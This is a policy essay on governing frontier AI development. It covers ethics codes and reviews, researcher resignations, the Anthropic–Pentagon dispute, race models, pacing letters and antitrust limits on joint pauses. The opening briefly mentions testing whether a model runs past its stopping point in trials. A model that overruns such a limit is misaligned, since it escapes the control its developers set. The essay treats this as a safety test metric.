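These rules govern a model's conduct, not that of the researchers who build it. A researcher could train a far more dangerous model without breaking any of them. They also cover only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models that it hosts, so a customer would have to find out which model runs a feature to know whether the rules apply. Microsoft is not yet using the draft code in training. It calls the code a "north star" and does not guarantee that its models follow it today. It plans to revise the code towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027.

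Microsoft could still turn the code into a condition on its researchers. For example, it could forbid them to release a model or use it internally if the model ran past its stopping point in more than one of 1,000 tests. The draft already contains a rule that testers can check, which is a large part of the work, but Microsoft would still have to make a decision depend on the result.

| Document | Stated value | A rule someone could break | Review before work starts | Consequence |
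|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Beneficial AI | Hardly any | None | None |
| Google, 2018 | Socially beneficial AI | Clear for weapons, weak for surveillance and general harm | Internal reviews of products and deals | Google could drop a project, but also the rule |
| Google, 2025 | Responsible development | No list of excluded uses | "Due diligence", with no fixed procedure | None stated |
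| Microsoft's draft, 2026 | Human control of AI | Clear, but for models | None for research | The model fails its task; nothing happens to staff |

### What codes and reviews change

Many sets of ethical principles for AI already exist. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations and sorted their contents into eleven values. None of the values appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six.

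The authors also found that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it. Transparency, for example, might mean publishing a model's code or merely telling customers that they are talking to a machine. The study covers only what organisations were willing to put in writing by 2019, so it can't show whether any of them behaved differently afterwards.

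McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested behaviour more directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM is the main international society for computing professionals. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each with an ethical decision to make. Telling some participants to consider the ACM's code had no observed effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

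This result does not prove that codes are useless, though it has often been cited as proof. With 168 people in two equal groups, the study would usually detect a shift of about 20 percentage points in answers to a yes-or-no question, but would usually miss a shift of 10. The decisions were also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by doing the right thing, and no one reviewed their choices. The result suggests that showing people a code, and doing nothing else, probably does not change their decisions much.

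Stanford University set a stronger condition in 2020, when its Institute for Human-Centered AI began releasing research grants only after applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants had to describe the main risks their project posed to society, state the principles they would use to reduce those risks, and explain how the project's design applied those principles. A panel from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology commented on each statement and could ask the researchers to revise it before the grant went ahead.

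The panel filled a gap in the existing review of research. American universities already review research on human subjects, but under federal rules the reviewers should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge it produces. A project that endangers nobody in the laboratory can therefore pass, no matter how harmful its results might be when applied.

*Ethics and society review: Ethics reflection as a precondition to research funding* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports on the first year, in which the panel handled 41 proposals. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

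These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported, and researchers who want another grant have reason to speak well of the process. The study had no comparison group that received money without a review, and it did not measure whether the projects did less harm. Still, the study shows that a review can come early enough to change a project without turning researchers against it.

A frontier developer could copy the Stanford method by giving large projects computing time only after a review. Small experiments could go ahead at once, but an experiment that might produce a dangerous new ability would wait. The reviewers would need to be independent enough to reject a project the chief executive wants, a problem Stanford's panel did not face.

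NeurIPS, a large AI conference, placed its review at the end of the research process. In 2020 it required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2022) collects the statements from all of that year's roughly 1,900 accepted papers and compares how willing different groups of researchers were to discuss harms as well as benefits. Such data can show what researchers thought worth mentioning, but not that writing the statements changed the research, which was already finished. Reviewers could not reject a paper because of its statement alone, and the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

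Timing is just as important inside companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people about ethics work in technology companies. The interviewees described colleagues who worked towards product launches, managers who rewarded what they could measure, and reorganisations that kept breaking up the relationships ethics staff relied on. So few interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they do suggest that an ethics team with no formal role in the decision to launch has to depend on persuasion and start again whenever the managers change.

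A company can ignore an ethics board that has no veto, as happened at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns. Its AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In June 2022, after a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, which led the company to pause the project, but a board can use this kind of pressure only once.

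### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI codes borrow their principles from medical ethics, such as doing no harm and respecting people's choices. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that these principles will not work as well in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and a duty to put the people it serves first, a long professional history with established norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

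| What supports principles in medicine | Situation in AI, according to Mittelstadt |
|---|---|
| A shared aim: doctors owe a duty to their patients | Developers work for companies and owe no comparable duty to the people their systems affect |
| A long professional history with detailed standards of good conduct | No single profession, and no long record of what a good developer does |
| Tested methods for turning principles into practice | Few proven methods |
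| Legal and professional sanctions, including the loss of a licence | Few sanctions beyond a company's own |

The clearest difference from medicine is that AI research lacks professional sanctions. A surgeon who ignores a patient's refusal can lose the right to practise anywhere in the country, whereas an AI researcher who ignores an employer's code may lose the job but can soon work for a competitor. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk AI and making ethical requirements binding on whole organisations as well as individuals. The second suggestion suits frontier AI well because no single engineer decides to train a frontier model.

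However, professional principles alone have not been enough in medicine either. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades so that they could observe the disease. The doctors had a duty to their patients, belonged to an old profession and could have lost their licences, but the study continued until a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed a law that led to compulsory review of research on human subjects.

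Tuskegee also supports the best reply to Mittelstadt, that norms can prepare the way for law. When Congress legislated on research ethics in 1974, it could draw on the rules on consent that judges at Nuremberg had set out in 1947 and those the World Medical Association had adopted in 1964. The laboratory rules that biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975 became terms of public funding within about a year. In AI, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary guidelines in 2019 that called for human oversight, robustness and transparency. The EU's AI Act now requires all three for high-risk systems. California's SB 53 likewise requires large frontier developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily.

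But a norm can take decades to become law, and it may never do so. Google's pledge on weapons lasted more than six years without Congress making it law, and then Google dropped it. Companies can also publish principles in the hope that legislators will consider the matter settled. A principle helps to prepare a law if it is specific enough for legislators to copy and if somebody records how it worked in practice. Microsoft's rule on stopping points would qualify once the company published test results. The first Asilomar principle is too vague, because no court could decide whether research was "beneficial".

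### The researcher who refuses or leaves

When neither a company nor the law enforces a principle, a researcher can still act on it alone. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, urged safety-minded staff at frontier developers to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he played down warnings about AI for years out of "motivated reasoning", believing whatever allowed the work to continue.

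Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the two usual excuses for continuing: that China must not get to recursive self-improvement first, and that each company would use it more morally than its rivals. He thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier, on the fatalism of colleagues who accept the race and try to do their part as safely as possible.

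Bengio offers researchers an alternative employer in LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, since he is asking researchers to leave organisations that compete with LawZero for talent. LawZero also makes his appeal more practical, because it gives researchers who leave a place to continue the work.

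In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) acknowledges that the best argument for staying is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because less conscientious people may take over if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The effect of a safety researcher's resignation depends on the replacement. Suppose the company fills the post after four months with someone who does 90% as much good. Over two years, the company loses four months of work and a tenth of the remaining 20, or about six months. If the researcher spends those two years at an independent laboratory that could not otherwise have filled its post, the laboratory gains 24 months of work. But if the researcher's work there is only a fifth as useful, because they no longer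 have access to the best models, the gain is equivalent to less than five months and staying is slightly better.

The case for staying therefore depends largely on the value of access, which varies by job. Research on a new monitoring method may need the company's own unreleased model. Other alignment research can now use open-weight models, some of which are close to the frontier. The case is much weaker for an engineer who makes models more capable, because resigning does no harm if the replacement is good and slows the race if the replacement is poor. People who stay for their influence are probably overestimating it if they cannot name a decision they changed in the past year.

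Benton chose a third course and joined METR, the independent evaluator. He is pessimistic about finding the political will to slow AI while the frontier remains "invisible to everyone outside the companies". An evaluator can make some of it visible, and a former insider knows where to look. However, evaluators rely on people inside the companies to answer their questions, and METR would find fewer such people if every safety-minded employee took Bengio's advice.

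The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He is usually named as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. His departure did not stop the bomb from being built, but it gave him unusual authority, and he spent the next half century campaigning for arms control, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. A resignation may matter more for what the person can say and do later than for the loss of their work.

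Refusing a single task is less drastic than leaving, but it requires some job security. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who develop software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from minor bugs to military work. Many saw a problem but could not resolve it, because they feared for their position or because the organisation rewarded something else. People with concerns were probably more likely to take part, so the study can't show how widespread such concerns are. Even so, it suggests that teaching engineers to notice ethical problems achieves little if they aren't free to act on them.

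A company could let staff decline any project that they believe breaks its published principles, without losing pay or rank, and require a written answer to their objection within 30 days. The board would receive the number of refusals, to help it see where the company was departing from its principles. Some exceptions would be necessary, because somebody has to test models for hacking and other dangerous abilities, and those tests can look like misuse. Refusals are also more effective when many employees act together. Google gave up Maven after thousands of its employees objected, most of whom stayed in their jobs.

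### When the state rejects a company's principles

A company that keeps its principles may have to refuse its own government's demands. In 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and insisted on being free to use the model for every lawful purpose. The dispute became public in February 2026. Anthropic did not concede, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which allows the department to keep a supplier's products out of its systems and contracts.

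Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal court in California | It found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | It upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |
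| 13 October | The same appeals court | Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again |

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could apply well beyond weapons. A developer that can update, restrict or withdraw a model can interfere with a military operation, but it also needs that ability in order to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. If other courts follow the ruling, military suppliers may have to give up either their safeguards or their contracts.

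The government's strongest argument is that nobody gave a private company like Anthropic the power to set the terms on which a country defends itself. Voters who dislike how a war is conducted can remove the government but not Anthropic's chief executive. Senator Kennedy made a similar complaint about the biologists in 1975.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the seller, since a company that declines to sell for certain purposes does not prevent the government from pursuing them. The law also has not settled the questions Anthropic raised. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. If Congress wrote its own limits, Anthropic would have less reason to write them into a contract, and the limits would apply to every supplier.

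Anthropic's experience suggests that narrow principles may last longer than broad ones, though one case cannot prove it. In the same month as it refused the Pentagon, the company kept its restrictions on two uses but gave up its promise to pause training if its models became too dangerous. The restrictions let the company say exactly what it was refusing, while the promise depended on uncertain tests and could have stopped its whole business. A board would do well to start with a few uses it is sure it would refuse, and to decide beforehand how much revenue it is prepared to lose over them.

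The lost revenue may go to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said that the agreement, too, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though critics objected that it still allowed any lawful use. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same written limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Anthropic.

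## Getting competing companies to match restraint

A developer that slows its research may lose customers and its lead to a rival that doesn't, a risk like the one Anthropic took with the Pentagon. Companies will restrain themselves together only if they gain little from speed, if they fear a disaster enough, or if something else makes restraint worthwhile.

### A worked game

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two companies race to build a powerful model, and each chooses to go safe or fast. Winning without a disaster is worth 100, and losing is worth nothing. A disaster costs both companies L, whoever causes it. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast company beats a safe one 80% of the time. Disaster follows 20% of fast wins and 5% of safe ones.

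If both companies choose the safe option, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance that its win brings no disaster, so its expected prize is 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. Each also faces a 5% chance of losing L. The same method gives the other results.

| Choices | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 47.5 − 0.05L each |
| One fast, one safe | 64 − 0.17L for the fast company, 19 − 0.17L for the safe one |
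| Both fast | 40 − 0.2L each |

Against a safe rival, going fast adds 16.5 to the expected prize and 12 percentage points to the chance of disaster. It is worthwhile if 0.12L is less than 16.5, which means L is below 137.5. Against a fast rival, going fast adds 21 to the expected prize and only 3 points to the chance of disaster, because the rival is already creating most of the danger. It is then worthwhile if L is below 700.

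| Cost of a disaster (L) | Both safe | Lone fast company | Its safe rival | Both fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (below 137.5) | 45 | 55.5 | 10.5 | 30 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| 300 (between 137.5 and 700) | 32.5 | 13 | −32 | −20 | The same as the rival |
| 800 (above 700) | 7.5 | −72 | −117 | −120 | Safe, whatever the rival does |

Trust makes a difference only between 137.5 and 700. In that range a company should go safe if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

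(21 − 0.03L) / (4.5 + 0.09L)

When L is 150, the company has to be 92% sure that its rival will cooperate. At 300 it has to be only 38% sure, and at 500 only 12%. Companies that greatly fear a disaster can therefore cooperate without trusting each other much.

The companies also need to know about each other's fear. Suppose both put L at 300, but each believes the other puts it at 100. Each expects its rival to go fast and goes fast too, since losing 20 is better than losing 32. They end up racing although both would have preferred to go safe. Public statements and shared incident reports can help correct this mistake, even if they aren't binding.

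When L is below 137.5, trust alone doesn't help, because a rival that is sure to go safe is the easiest to beat. Only a penalty for going fast does. If L is 50, a penalty above 10.5 lets two companies that trust each other stay safe, and a penalty above 19.5 makes going safe the better choice even against a fast rival. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalties have to be twice as large.

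L is the cost of a disaster to the company, which may be a small fraction of the cost to everyone else. Courts can raise L by making companies pay for the damage they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The result depends even more on how much speed helps a company win. If a fast company beat a safe one 60% of the time instead of 80%, the two thresholds would fall from 137.5 and 700 to about 6 and 33. A rule that makes a small lead less valuable, such as a waiting period for every company, could therefore achieve more than another warning about disaster.

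### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

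Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

The surprising result is about information. The table applies the model's formulas to four examples.

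| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, the leading team gives up safety if a rival is close behind. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3 between the top two, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The exception is the last row of the table, where enmity is low and skill matters little. In that case, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is still safest if no team knows any capability,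 including its own.

Frontier developers publish test scores with almost every release, so they are closer to the right-hand column than to the case where teams know nothing about each other. This does not make secrecy a good policy, because the teams in this model choose once, simultaneously, and cannot react to what they learn. They also learn only about each other's capability, not about how their rivals behave. A company may speed up if it learns that a rival is close, but it may also feel able to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped.

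### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, treat careful development as a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. If p is the chance that the rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

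p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In the worked game with L at 300, a company's payoff is 32.5 if both companies are safe (a), −32 if it is safe and its rival is fast (b), 13 if it is fast and its rival is safe (c), and −20 if both are fast (d). Askell and her co-authors derive five factors from the formula, each of which changes one of its terms.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Example of a measure |
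|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | An outsider confirms what the rival is doing |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for models that pass safety tests |
| Low exposure | b rises | Customers on long contracts stay with a company that slows down |
| Low advantage | c falls | A waiting period stops a fast company from exploiting its lead |
| Shared downside | d falls | Courts make careless companies pay for damage |

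Other industries value speed as well, but drug companies, for example, do not abandon safety to be first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have set a minimum standard of safety that competition cannot lower. They also compare two industry self-regulation schemes. The US nuclear operators' institute has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor its work and impose real sanctions. If that is right, an AI industry body would also need the backing of a government regulator.

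### Newer studies

In 2026 several economists studied races in which companies can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it exposes both to a shared disaster. As in the worked game, the firms race if the danger is low and may either race or hold back together if it is intermediate. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Hidden internal models make it harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness about capability therefore helps here, whereas it usually did harm in the 2013 model.

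Openness can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop than go first. Very quick detection removes this problem. Until companies can detect a stop that quickly, agreeing on a date for everyone to stop would be safer than an understanding that each will follow the other.

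*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, this takes them 18 months in the model, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit disappears. The White House Accord would not slow the race in the model, because it sets no limit on speed.

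These figures are less reliable than they look, because the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers race at the assumed speed. The comparison between restraint by one company and a rule for all of them is more useful than any of the percentages.

Real people may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online to play a race game and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either a safe action, which moved them one step, or an unsafe action, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and the player who got furthest won a prize. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of losing everything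 after a win, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally dislike risk would go unsafe less often. They found neither effect. When they looked for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of going unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, at least when the two were level and the player had just gone safe. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

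Since the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them. The game also left out the shared disaster that makes AI races unusual, and two players who both chose the unsafe option earned more per round than two who both chose the safe one. Still, the tendency to copy a rival's last move is plausible, and it suggests that one company's visible lapse could undo restraint that took months to build.

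Companies might worry that warning others about a danger will reveal their own progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, finds that a verified warning can lead a rival to make its next investment sooner. But if a company warns only to reduce the risk of a shared accident, the warning still lowers that risk overall. Fear of speeding up a rival is therefore a weak excuse for not warning about a serious danger.

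### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement warned that AI systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

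The letter did not ask any company to slow down at that time. It did not specify a threshold at which pacing should begin or who would decide when to start, and its signatories did not promise to refuse any work. They wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

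The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their workforces, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's AI company was absent.

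Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that the letter was still "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed as much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was mild but thought a stronger text would have attracted fewer signatures. Mild wording was probably the right choice for this letter, because its main value was to show each company that senior people at its rivals were worried too. In the worked game, that knowledge can lead two frightened companies to switch from fast to safe, but it has no effect if the companies expect to lose little in a disaster.

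### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, which mattered because his company had been missing from the employees' letter. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

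None of the three replies named a speed, a date or a measurement. The only step in Amodei's plan that a company could take immediately was to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

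Sacks set a fair test, although a company that slows down alone may lose ground. Of the four companies, only Anthropic is known to have partly met the test since, by postponing its next training run. OpenAI's delay in September was because of a security failure, not to match a rival.

### Investors and stock listings

Investors have reasons to resist a slower pace. Axios reported in the summer that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. This is a loose measure, but it means a slowdown could hurt many pension funds as well as the developers' owners, and they would complain to politicians.

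ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the profit motive among the obstacles to pacing and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock listings. In an interview released on the day of the endorsements, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may be true, but a private company also has investors who expect a return, and it discloses less than a public one.

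Investors did not punish Anthropic on the day it announced its November delay, but they may be less patient with a longer one. A company that plans to go public could reduce later pressure by describing its stopping rules in the documents it gives investors beforehand. Shareholders would then have bought their shares knowing that a delay was possible, and would find it harder to complain that it surprised them.

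### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

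The promise fits the theory well. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk, and OpenAI offered a merger in advance. A losing company that joins the winner also has less reason to take risks to go faster near the end. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, so it could always find that the condition had not been met. The company also needs its investors' money, and few would fund a business that might hand its work to a competitor.

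The present status of the promise is unclear. In April, Altman (2026) set out new principles for the company in *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) found no mention in them of stepping aside for another project. Altman instead writes that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world, and he promises openness about future changes to the principles. The omission does not formally withdraw the earlier promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

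OpenAI could clarify whether the promise still applies and who would decide whether a rival had met the condition. It would also need legal advice, because competition authorities look for deals in which one leading company stops competing with another.

### What competition law allows

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the same form, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

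Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. A society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Courts might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't customers, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

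*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume work once the danger was under control. Felstead assesses several versions of this scheme.

| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
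| Each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate: easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Companies sign a pact to pause together | High: a court may condemn it automatically |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a set threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A written promise, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also help to prove that an agreement existed, so the law discourages them.

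Companies can still cooperate without an exemption. They can jointly ask Congress for binding rules. They can usually also share information about attacks and software flaws, do joint safety research and develop common tests, provided that each decides alone when to train, what to release and what to charge. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they act on it. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. Altman has also said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before it acts on safety.

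AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can agree to limit the pace of AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned the companies' sincerity because they were seeking more regulation and freedom from competition law at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

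The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let a few rich companies agree privately on how fast their market changes, and they could use it to keep prices high or newcomers out. But a company can consistently want both a binding rule and permission to follow a similar one voluntarily until the binding rule exists. A narrow exemption could cover only limits on training and internal use that depend on safety tests. It could require a government observer at every meeting, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

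Public officials have taken opposing positions on coordinated restraint. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued on 3 September, called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. These lawmakers, from New York, Illinois and California, cannot protect anyone from federal competition law. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that by 21 September the four companies were facing a lawsuit accusing them of having already illegally agreed to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers.

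The suit will probably need more evidence than the public endorsements. Under Supreme Court precedent, similar behavior by companies does not by itself amount to an agreement, and these four have not even slowed down in similar ways. But even a weak case may make lawyers nervous about the next joint statement. A company that wants its rivals to follow can lower the risk by announcing what it will do regardless of what they do, and letting them decide how to respond.

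### Does a race to the top work?

In Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", one company adopts a good practice and rivals copy it to keep their standing with employees, customers and the press. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that people underestimate it because nobody directs it. He says it works to some extent even when the company isn't in the lead. Nobody appears to have tested the claim independently, but the record of the past few years offers a rough check.

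| Practice | First step | What happened next | Cost in speed or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own, and 16 companies made related promises in Seoul | Low |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised to follow within days and announced agreements with four outside assessors in November | Low to moderate |
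| Exception for what rivals do | Anthropic widened its own in 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI included similar clauses in 2025 | None: it relaxes a condition |
| Automatic pause | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, citing competition among its reasons | High |
| Refusing weapons work | Google, 2018 | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 | High |
| Delaying a training run without an incident | Anthropic, November 2026 | No rival was known to have followed by early December | High |

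Embedded evaluators are the best example in support of Amodei's argument. After he announced the practice, a direct competitor called it a great idea, promised to copy it, and then signed agreements. Safety frameworks also spread, but partly because of governments. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit, and the Seoul commitments came out of another summit.

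Companies seem to copy practices that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and someone else might have chosen different ones. But the pattern fits the worked game, because a company can publish a framework or give an evaluator access without giving up much of its chance of winning, while an automatic pause could make it lose.

The exceptions for rivals' behaviour also suggest that bad practices can spread in the same way as good ones. Two of Anthropic's main competitors published similar exceptions within six months of Anthropic's. This does not prove copying, since all three faced the same pressure. But a company that claims credit for spreading its safeguards should also accept some responsibility if others adopt its loopholes.

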